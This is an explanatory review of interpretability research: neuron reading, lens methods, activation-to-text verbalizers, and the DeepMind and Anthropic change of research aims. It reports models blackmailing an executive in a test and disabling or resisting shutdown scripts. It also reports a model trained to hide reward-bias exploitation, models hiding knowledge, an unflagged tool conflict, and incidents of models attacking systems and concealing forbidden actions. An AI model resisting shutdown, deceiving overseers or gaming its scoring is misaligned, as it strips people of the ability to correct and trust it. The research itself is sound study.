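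The third finding is that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to that fact. Researchers had worried that a fact spread over many neurons would be unreadable even if each neuron was clear. Shone and Dunlap confirmed that facts are spread out, since they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get one wrong. Because the neurons are related to the fact but may also help with many others, it is easier to read how a model recalls a fact than to edit it. However, a related neuron may not explain the recall. A Houston neuron is related to a question about Dallas, but it doesn't explain how the model knows that Dallas is in Texas.

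In their companion post, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety work. They used either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons based on what activated them and what they output, without training on labelled examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Google DeepMind researchers had found the same weakness in sparse autoencoder features.

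The neurons did better at steering. Adding their output vectors to the residual stream changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models, including backdoors, which appear only after a particular trigger, and emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more widely. For this, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron before and after the extra training, which had largely reused functions the neurons already had.

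They also studied models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the forgetting methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it, and the neurons helped show how. Partial understanding is useful in practice here, because testing only the models' answers could suggest that the knowledge was gone.

### From readable neurons to explained behaviour

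Naming a neuron is like learning what one variable in a program stands for. Reverse-engineering the program also requires knowing how the variables combine, and there is much less evidence about how neurons combine. Arora and colleagues, who made the first strong case for neurons in 2026, say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They want better ways to group neurons and describe the groups, and have since built an automated system for this.

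Three other researchers doubted that Cammarata's essay changes much, according to *Media Monitor*. Chris Potts of Stanford, who had commented on a draft of Arora and colleagues' paper, said the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the state of the field.

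All three responded before Goodfire published its technical paper in November. The paper's measurements answer part of Potts's complaint but do less to answer Hilton's. Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% could both be roughly right, because the first is the share of neuron poles with one main job and the second is an estimate of how much of the whole computation people understand.

The choice of text is another open problem. testingthewaters asks what prompts and documents Goodfire used, and proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. A neuron for Colorado may fail this test, since anyone can see that a text about Denver is about Colorado. The neuron that writes "John" for a password-cracking program comes closer to passing, because its effect is not obvious from the texts that activate it. The passages that Goodfire's model wrote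 to activate neurons go somewhat beyond ordinary text, but they were designed to trigger known functions, so they are a poor guide to what those neurons do on a jailbreak or on the system prompts and written principles that developers emphasise in training.

The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about buying Goodfire or working with it. Cammarata has said that some people took the claims too far and that the findings are not a full solution. Cammarata also acknowledges that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

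## Reading activations without tracing the mechanism

Even if every neuron were readable, researchers would still have to work out how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce one token. Many practical questions require much less understanding. For example, an auditor may only want to know whether a model has recognised that a scenario is a test. The auditor can try to read this from the residual stream without knowing how the model recognised it. They can then change the activation and see whether the model behaves differently.

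### The logit lens and attention knockout

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the simplest method of this kind, the logit lens, in 2020. It applies the model's final rescaling step and unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a ranking of tokens at every layer. The method assumes that earlier layers store information in the same directions as the last layer, an assumption that the forum post *J-Lens* calls faulty.

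In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found the logit lens useful but often brittle. They trained a separate correction for each layer so that the readout would match the model's final prediction. This tuned lens was more reliable on models with up to 20 billion parameters, but it is designed to anticipate the answer, a drawback for someone looking for the steps before it.

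Attention knockout shows how information moves between tokens. The researcher stops one position from attending to another in a few neighbouring layers and measures how far the probability of the right answer falls. Geva and colleagues used this in 2023 to study how models recall facts. The probability fell when they blocked the final position from attending to the words that state the relation in earlier layers, or to the subject's name in later ones. They concluded that early MLP layers gather many facts about the subject at its own position, and that attention later moves the relevant one to the final position.

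Nanda gives a similar account of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026). At "Jordan", the model looks up basketball, Chicago and other facts before the text indicates that the sport will be needed. Knockout can show when the model moves such a fact and from where, but not how the MLP weights store it.

### Averaging the effects of a small change

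The Jacobian lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to translate neurons' outputs into words, corrects the logit lens differently from the tuned lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They measured how a tiny change to the residual stream at one layer affects the final residual stream at the same position and later ones.

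A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry gives the change in one output number per unit of change in one input number. If **h**(*l*, *t*) is the residual stream at layer *l* and position *t*, the lens for that layer is

**J**ₗ = average of ∂**h**(final, *t*′) / ∂**h**(*l*, *t*)

The average covers a thousand prompts, all positions *t* in them, and all positions *t*′ from *t* onwards. To read an activation **h**, the researchers compute

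softmax(**W** norm(**J**ₗ**h**))

where **W** is the unembedding matrix and norm is the final rescaling step. Without **J**ₗ, this is the logit lens.

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and a middle layer stores "spider" as (1, 0), while the unembedding vector for "spider" is (0, 1). The logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0. If the later layers usually turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), **J**ₗ does too, and applying it before unembedding gives a score of 1.

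Averaging over contexts separates a concept from its use on a particular prompt. Suppose a small push along the spider direction raises the logit for "spider" by 0.5 in half of all contexts, and the logit for "8" by 2 in the 1% of contexts that ask about legs. The average increases are 0.25 and 0.02, so the lens decodes the direction as "spider".

The tuned lens does not make this separation. On a prompt where the model has to identify Mars before answering "red", the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model. According to Nanda, the tuned lens's trained correction learns everything that tends to follow from a concept, while the Jacobian lens measures the effect of a push too small to set off the further processing that would produce those associations.

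### Changing a spider into an ant

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it in the middle layers. To test whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues wrote the activation as

**h** = *a* **s** + *b* **n** + **r**

where **s** and **n** are the lens's directions for "spider" and "ant", and **r** is everything else. They exchanged *a* and *b* at every token and left **r** alone. The model's answer changed to "6".

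On 50 questions of this type, swapping the unspoken intermediate concept for a random one from the same category produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against the possibility that the spider direction contained a little of "8" and that the swap therefore changed the answer directly. Nanda found this evidence convincing overall, though on some prompts in Qwen 3.6 27B the two swaps were about equally effective.

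The researchers also estimated each concept's direction without the lens by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways. They split this direction into a part made from 25 lens directions and a remainder, then swapped each part separately on 90 questions.

| What was swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The lens's own directions | 60% |
| The lens part of the separate estimate | 61% |
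| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The lens part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance in the estimated directions, but it had most of the effect on the answer. This is much better evidence that the model uses this part than a successful probe would be.

Many parts of the model can use the same direction. Swapping the direction for France with the one for China changed the answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 question templates about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had detected only weakly, especially numbers. The model may handle small numbers in some other way or represent them in directions that the lens does not find.

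### Information that the model does not use

A concept can appear in the lens without affecting the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and swapped the direction for the passage's language with the direction for another. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence. The lens had shown "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks.

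The model can also use information that the lens does not show. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When asked how long a line was, it answered "46", and numbers did appear. Swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not move the line breaks. Researchers already knew that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the same kind of count along a curve, which a list of words would miss.

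Gurnee and colleagues compare the contents of the lens to the global workspace, which in one theory of consciousness makes a few items available to many brain processes at once. They take no position on whether models have experiences. Some of their results fit the comparison. Removing the ten most active lens directions at each token, over a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but hardly affected multiple-choice questions or judgements of whether a text was positive. The lens directions accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, so most of what the model represents lies outside them.

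This limits what an auditor can conclude when the lens shows nothing suspicious. After enough practice, a model might carry out a harmful behaviour automatically, without any sign of it in the lens. A harmful plan might also involve a concept with no single-token name. Even "prompt injection", the term for instructions hidden in material that a model reads, appears only as two separate words.

Even when the lens shows something, its role in the model's behaviour can be hard to establish. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens as the model read the scenario. After the directions for these words were removed, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. Gurnee and colleagues concluded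 that recognising the test had helped to prevent blackmail. Nanda points out that the intervention may simply have stopped the model from writing words like "test", and that this would have changed the text that followed.

Nanda thinks the lens is good for suggesting hypotheses but less good for confirming them. A commenter on the review tested it on a model that sometimes followed hints without saying so. A detector based on the lens scored 0.746, and one that only counted words in the transcript scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance for calling the lens better.

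### Refining the lens

The Jacobian lens's readout is mostly noise for roughly the first third of a model's layers, either because those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or because the lens cannot find it. *R-Lens* shows that the second explanation is right at least some of the time. It calculates the slopes with the rules that Arora and colleagues used to trace neurons, which treat some non-linear factors as constants. At the word "Verona", the new lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the Jacobian lens ranked it below a thousand other tokens. Removing the new lens's directions also generally lowered accuracy on two-step questions more than removing the Jacobian lens's directions did. The readout did not improve in the smallest models, and the advantage grew with model size.

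Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) combined these rules with a way to handle text positions that produce very noisy slopes, which distort an average that counts all positions equally. Their J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, so each layer still has just one matrix. The weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. The method also filters out spurious tokens. They report that it finds intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier version.

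Ostrow, Qian and Toni J.B. (2026) show in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the original lens favours directions whose effects grow across layers and stay consistent across positions and contexts. They confirmed this on a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, where they could control how consistent the features were. An important direction with different effects in different contexts could therefore disappear in the average.

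Nanda and two junior researchers reproduced many of the findings in Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens fitted on only 25 prompts. *J-Lens* reports a failed replication on GPT-2, a far smaller model. Gurnee and colleagues did not know whether small models have the same organisation.

### Turning an activation into text

A ranked list of words cannot express how they are related. A readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not specify who has how many of what. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, produced full descriptions by training two language models together. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average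 of

‖**h** − *R*(*V*(**h**))‖²

where *V* is the verbalizer and *R* the reconstructor.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both began as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor kept only the layers up to the one that supplied the activation. At first the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never seen such an activation as an input, so the Anthropic researchers first trained it on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the original texts. They then trained the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, giving higher rewards to descriptions that led to better reconstructions, while training the reconstructor to predict the activation from the description.

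With the summaries alone, the reconstructor recovered 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and by the end of training it recovered 60% to 80%. The reconstruction error doesn't penalize false or unreadable text, so the two networks could in principle have developed a private code. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information.

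Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the descriptions in five settings where they could anticipate what the activations should contain. Results improved during training for all three Claude models they studied, though sometimes only a little. On a classification test, for instance, Claude Opus 4.6's descriptions went from 83% to 86%. These tests do not show that the method is better than simpler ones because, as they acknowledge, a language model that could read the original prompt would probably do well on all of them.

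Researchers can edit a description to test whether what it describes affects the model's output. Opus 4.6 wrote the same rhyme about a starving rabbit as Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to Opus's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

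This edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. In a more informative experiment, the user asked for an odd number but the system prompt offered a reward for even ones. Opus usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, even though the edit did not name the answer. But the behaviour itself was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

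### Results in auditing

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an automated auditor a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden aim. The model was first trained on documents about an invented study of biases in reward models, which score answers during training. It then learned to exploit these supposed biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases.

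Auditors using the verbalizer sometimes found this cause without access to the training data. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. According to the website Noqta, auditors succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the verbalizer, compared with under 3% for the baselines. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that linked them.

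The verbalizer's advantage depended on what else the auditor had access to. When the auditor could search the first-stage training text, which contained the invented study, searching worked well and the verbalizer added nothing. The verbalizer also did not help the auditor find significantly more of the individual habits. The choice of layer mattered too, since a verbalizer for a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the reward models behind them.

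The verbalizer had also started as a copy of the model with the hidden aim, so its weights already held traces of the invented study, while the sparse autoencoder had no such advantage. The verbalizer may have relied partly on those traces when it named the study. Its answer is still useful to an auditor, but it is weaker evidence about what the activation contained.

The researchers also used the method to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if the method's description of any of them mentioned an evaluation. More than 5% of responses counted on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions also met the criterion, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The measure rose and fell as expected when the researchers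 strengthened or weakened the model's internal signal for being tested. But its absolute level means little, because it depends on how many tokens they sample. In the blackmail scenario, it gave a lower rate than counting the responses in which the model said it was being tested.

### Invented detail

The descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one named a source the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often right than claims about names or quotations. They also found that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several nearby tokens. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

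Researchers can check claims about the prompt against the prompt itself. They have no comparable way to check a statement such as "the model suspects a test", and the error rate for such statements could be higher or lower than for claims about the prompt. Each description also takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token in a text becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens.

The Jacobian lens is easier to check than the verbalizer because it is a fixed matrix. Anyone can calculate exactly which part of an activation raised the score for "spider". The matrix summarises the effects of many unexplained layers, but no further network interprets the result. The verbalizer is itself an unexplained language model, so researchers cannot tell which part of an activation led to a phrase. It might infer something that the activation does not contain, and it may be unable to describe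 something that the activation does contain, such as the trigger for a backdoor.

### Variables and algorithms

Nanda distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms, and places the Jacobian lens in the first group. When Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. This reveals the order of the steps, but not whether the model got from 21 to 42 by doubling, by adding 21 to itself or by looking up the digits separately, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it adds.

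The distinction is not always sharp, because a model may have variables that record what it is about to do. In Qwen 3.6 27B, Nanda and colleagues found that Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared in the lens on ambiguous sentences, often shortly before words such as "song" or "poem". Pushing the activations away from these tokens made the model worse at working out the context. If this preliminary result holds up, the lens can sometimes show that a model has started a particular procedure, but not how the model carries it out.

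Researchers can also use readings to decide where to look for a mechanism. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to compute a sum whose answer was 491, but researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Natural language descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and later relied on that result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then drew an attribution graph, which showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question. When the model wrote its answer, it attended more strongly to its own earlier result than to the tool's.

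## Google DeepMind and Anthropic change their research aims

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic now prefer an approach close to reading a model's state first and tracing the mechanism only if a question remains. Both used to aim to reverse-engineer language models completely. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it had dropped this aim, and Anthropic's team announced a year later that its priorities had also changed. These decisions are limited evidence that the goal is impossible, because impossibility was not the only reason the teams gave, and a team that needs results soon may leave an achievable goal to someone else.

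### What the teams do now

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and seven colleagues say that Google DeepMind's team used to work mainly toward a deep, general understanding of networks. The team now starts from a problem it thinks must be solved before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The researchers choose a proxy task, a measurable test on today's models that should track progress on the real problem. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, training a probe or reading the model's written reasoning, and develop something more elaborate only if those fail. They aim to limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks, then look for a test that the new idea can pass.

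They admit that much of this is not mechanistic interpretability. In one study, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given maths problems and told that it would be shut down before it finished them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked not to. The researchers read its reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they rewrote the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they never examined its activations. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not hold for other models.

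Google DeepMind's companion post *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?* (2025) lists problems the team considers promising, including working out whether a model that did something harmful was scheming or merely confused, and using probes to build monitors that take little compute to run. The team considers interpretability good for qualitative insight but weak on completeness and precision, so it avoids goals that require either. It would rather gather enough evidence about one incident than try to prove that a model is safe in general.

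Lindsey describes Anthropic's old agenda as splitting models into interpretable components and explaining how these interact to produce behaviour. The team now puts more weight on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It looks for misaligned behaviour that models do not put into words, and investigates the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction.

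Google DeepMind's main example of the new approach came from Lindsey's group at Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misbehaviour had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When the researchers subtracted a steering vector, a direction in activation space that represented being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. They made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoder features did no better.

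This did not require knowing how Sonnet recognises a test. But the result is harder to interpret without that knowledge, because the vector might also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour and so caused some of the 8%. Nanda and colleagues doubt this, but call it an important possibility to check. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave.

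### The obstacles they ran into

Google DeepMind's team gave five reasons for thinking that near-complete reverse-engineering is still far off. Four of them are familiar from the attempts themselves:

- Models may store features in superposition, sometimes spread across several layers.
- Sparse autoencoders and similar methods leave a large error that the team thinks "shows no signs of going away".
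- Models compensate for missing components, which makes ablations hard to interpret.
- Models designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough at the frontier.

These obstacles apply to current methods and may not be permanent. The first obstacle looks less certain than it did in 2025. If Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, researchers may not need to separate their functions, though superposition in the residual stream would remain. The last obstacle rules out replacing frontier models with sparse ones but does not affect methods that take apart an existing model.

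The fifth reason is that models now do much of their work over many steps. Most circuit research explains a single run of the network, which produces one token. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, each sampled from the model's probabilities. Gradients cannot pass through this random sampling, so methods that rely on them cannot trace a computation past a sampled token.

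Suppose a model that has made a mistake writes "Wait" 30% of the time. It reaches the right answer 90% of the time when it writes "Wait" and 20% of the time when it doesn't, so its overall success rate is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41%. An attribution graph might show why "Wait" was likely at that point, but not why writing it raises the success rate from 41% to 90%, because that depends on everything the model writes afterwards.

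Google DeepMind's researchers helped develop a method that treats each sentence of a model's reasoning as a step. They rerun the model, say, 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compare how often it gets the right answer. In this example, they would expect about 41 correct answers from the first set of runs and 90 from the second. The comparison measures how much the sentence matters, but it doesn't show how the model's weights produced the sentence.

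The same weights produce every token, so an account that predicted the network's output on any input would also predict each step of a long chain of reasoning. Long reasoning therefore does not rule out a complete account in principle. It is a greater problem for partial accounts, because a trace of one token covers a tiny part of the behaviour that people want explained.

Lindsey also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult. This is significant because Lindsey's team put the most effort into circuit tracing, but most of the reasons in the update are about what safety work needs now. Google DeepMind's team accepts that the ambitious goal might succeed with more time and investment. Its strongest argument for changing course, it says, is how useful the new approach seems, not how badly the old one did.

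### Why they wanted results sooner

Models now do things that interpretability researchers could once only hypothesise about. According to Google DeepMind's team, before 2025 researchers had seen almost no behaviour that depended on a model recognising that it was being tested. Lindsey mentions incidents in which models, including Claude, attacked other people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" during such an incident, and they cannot wait years for a complete account of its weights.

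A model's written reasoning is also becoming less reliable as evidence of what the model is doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, monitors that read activations become more valuable, even if they explain very little about how the network works.

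The choice of research also depends on how soon researchers expect AGI. Google DeepMind's team wants its research to pay off within about ten years and particularly values work that would help if AGI arrived in two to five. A team that gave complete reverse-engineering a 30% chance of success within 15 years would have good reason to work on something else if it expected dangerous systems within five, even though it didn't think the goal was hopeless. Someone who expected AGI much later could accept the same technical evidence and still pursue complete reverse-engineering.

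Urgency had also been an argument for more interpretability research. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a race between understanding models and making them more capable. He wanted the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI, a check-up that would reveal deception, power-seeking and many other problems. Based on recent results, especially on circuits, Amodei thought this could work, and he bet strongly on reaching it within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

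Anthropic has not reached that goal as of December 2026. Lindsey reports that tools for turning activations into text now form the basis of monitors the company runs in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If "by 2027" means the end of that year, Anthropic still has time, and the longer bet runs until at least 2030. Neither is a good test of reverse-engineering, because good enough probes and activation-to-text tools could detect most problems without explaining how the model works. Amodei's essay presented circuits as the way to get a diagnostic scan, but Anthropic's team now hopes to get useful diagnoses without a full map of the circuits.

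### Can the explanation be short enough?

The strategic reasons don't settle whether a complete explanation would be useful to a person. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that complex systems cannot be compressed into short explanations. If a model's abilities depend on a huge number of small, interacting regularities, an explanation short enough to read will leave most of them out.

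Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, each holding one bit of information that matters, and an English word conveys about ten bits. A full description of the model would take roughly 100 billion words. If using human concepts made the description a thousand times shorter, it would still run to 100 million words, or about 200,000 pages.

How well a model divides into parts that someone can understand separately matters more than the length of its full description. Nobody can keep a whole operating system in mind, but programmers can look up the part they need, and AI agents could read far more than a person. Modular addition compressed well because a few waves describe the whole table of answers, while the word associations in the one-layer transformer of 2021 did not compress well.

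Google DeepMind's team suspects that language models contain both a legible part, which accounts for the main influences on behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics, which also affects performance. The field's successes have come from the legible part, with little progress on the rest. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is therefore strong against a short, complete account of a language model, but weaker against a long one that researchers could search. It does not count against a short account of one behaviour if the messy part has little effect on that behaviour.

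That condition is hard to check, so Nanda doubts that interpretability can guarantee safety. In *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* (2025), an interview published a few months before the team's announcement, Nanda said that the hope of fully understanding models "hasn't really panned out", and he saw no realistic prospect of understanding a model well enough to provide the robust guarantees that some people want. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, summarised this as a warning that the most ambitious vision for interpretability was probably dead.

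Even if researchers could correctly explain what a model does on 99.9% of prompts, a hidden trigger that worked on one prompt in a million could fall within the remaining 0.1%. Raising the figure to 99.99% would still leave room for 100 such triggers. To guarantee safety, researchers would need to know that the model does nothing dangerous on the unexplained prompts, and they cannot infer that from how few there are.

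Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, replied to Google DeepMind's team, and a commenter on his reply applied this problem to weaker definitions of full understanding. Because a person cannot hold all of a model's detail in mind, full understanding might require only the ability to answer any particular question, given plenty of time. The commenter argued that a perfect answer would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that made it wrong, and that compensating components and heads that work against the answer make it difficult to find even an answer that is probably right. The commenter also wondered why anyone would call such a modest aim ambitious.

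Nanda's argument is convincing against claims that a partial explanation proves a model safe. It shows that an almost complete explanation might not provide the certainty people wanted, but not that a complete one is impossible. It also does not favour the pragmatic methods, since a probe gives no guarantee either. Google DeepMind's team accepts this and treats these methods as one source of evidence among several.

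### The case for continuing

Gao, who led the work on sparse transformers, published a reply, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), four days after Google DeepMind's announcement. Speaking personally and not for OpenAI, Gao gives two reasons to keep aiming for full understanding.

The first is that behaviour alone may not distinguish competing explanations, for example when a model might be scheming. Gao compares outside testing with adding print statements to a faulty program. Each experiment provides a little information, and the combined results can be misleading. A debugger, which shows the program's internal state as it runs, can expose several wrong assumptions at once.

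The other reason is that future AI will probably be very different from current models. Someone who fixes software by changing settings until it works cannot tell when the fault will return. Gao thinks many pragmatic safety methods will certainly fail at some point, and that their supporters are hoping they will last long enough. Researchers who knew why a method worked would be more likely to see that a new model was about to break it.

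This is a good argument for understanding mechanisms, but only if what researchers learn about one model applies to others. The circuits found so far often differ between models, even when the models do the same task. Gao hopes to work up from small models, using an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1 to help build one at the level of GPT-2.

Gao also disputes the idea that ambitious research lacks clear measures of progress. The attention heads in the 2022 indirect-object circuit have 1,664 channels in total. According to Gao, researchers can now use sparse models to explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, under a slightly stricter ablation test. But the 2022 circuit came from GPT-2 small, an existing model, while OpenAI trained the models behind the later circuits to have few connections. Gao acknowledges this difference and thinks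 researchers could extend the methods to existing models.

Every current technique scores zero on the strictest measures Gao can think of. Gao thinks this leaves plenty of room to measure improvement, and wants the field to give more credit for passing harder tests. A sceptic could reply that techniques would also score zero if the goal were unreachable. The scores can't be used to distinguish these two views until a technique scores above zero.

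Another commenter on the post thought the two sides might agree about how promising today's projects are but disagree about how long to wait. On this view, a research programme whose current results look very limited can still be promising if it might lead somewhere after ten years of work, perhaps with a great deal of help from AI. Faster AI research could shorten the wait but also bring dangerous systems sooner, so it does not clearly favour either strategy.

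### What proxy tasks reward

Google DeepMind's team wants to judge ambitious research, like all other research, by its results on useful tasks. The team thinks its own work on sparse autoencoders shows why. During 2024, it improved the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity without learning what the autoencoders were good for. It learned much more by testing them on practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests.

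*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), an essay replying to the team, objects that this standard favors interpretability methods that beat a baseline, whether or not they produce any understanding. This happens because interpretability methods take extra effort but have to compete with simpler methods that explain nothing. The essay gives Anthropic's natural language autoencoders as an example, because their descriptions are untraceable and sometimes invented.

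Some of Google DeepMind's own examples support the objection. The team praises an exercise in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and others tried to discover it. But it concedes that the investigators had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of the successful methods amounted to an elaborate text search. A method can therefore do well on a test of understanding without helping researchers understand the model.

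The team acknowledges this risk, warning that a lie detector that flags only statements such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and miss real deception. It proposes to keep checking whether the task still represents the real problem, and to design tasks that require understanding, such as predicting the result of an intervention or finding the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from behaving deceptively. A mechanistic explanation that passed such tests on unfamiliar inputs would have proved useful.

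This answers the objection for explanations that researchers can already test, but it is less helpful for research whose benefits may take years to appear. A 2021 analysis of one-layer transformers would have lost to simple baselines on almost any practical task, yet later work on larger models relied on its account of attention heads. A commenter on the team's announcement argued more broadly that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their discoveries would be used. Others replied that most progress comes from small improvements.

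Google DeepMind's team partly agrees with the critics. Its members think some of the field should do purely curiosity-driven work, though they disagree about how much. They expect researchers to favour such work anyway because they enjoy it, so they want the next researcher who joins the field to be more pragmatic. This advice concerns the balance of the field and would not justify ending ambitious research.

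### How far the field has moved

At the end of 2025, most of the field was still trying to reverse-engineer models. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of research agendas, estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering. These estimates are rough, and some people are counted in both. They predate Anthropic's announcement, so the balance has probably shifted since.

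Several groups still want to reverse-engineer models completely, including those working on parameter decomposition and OpenAI's sparse transformers. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box and aims to help build frontier systems that people can understand. It believes this can happen before companies widely deploy superintelligent models, but is not certain.

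Goodfire also does the kind of work that Google DeepMind's team recommends. In September 2026, its researchers reported in *Models know when they're reward hacking* an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored. They built probes that detect the signal with little compute while the model runs. A company can pursue both strategies, and income from this kind of work may help fund the other.

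Circuit research has also continued at Anthropic. The company's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026 included a study of whether a feature's connections to later parts of a model predict how well it will steer behaviour, and the June issue described a new type of sparse autoencoder. In August, less than four months before Lindsey's announcement, Turner and colleagues published their attempt to remove interference weights from a one-layer transformer. They introduced the work with the hope of reading a network like a computer program.
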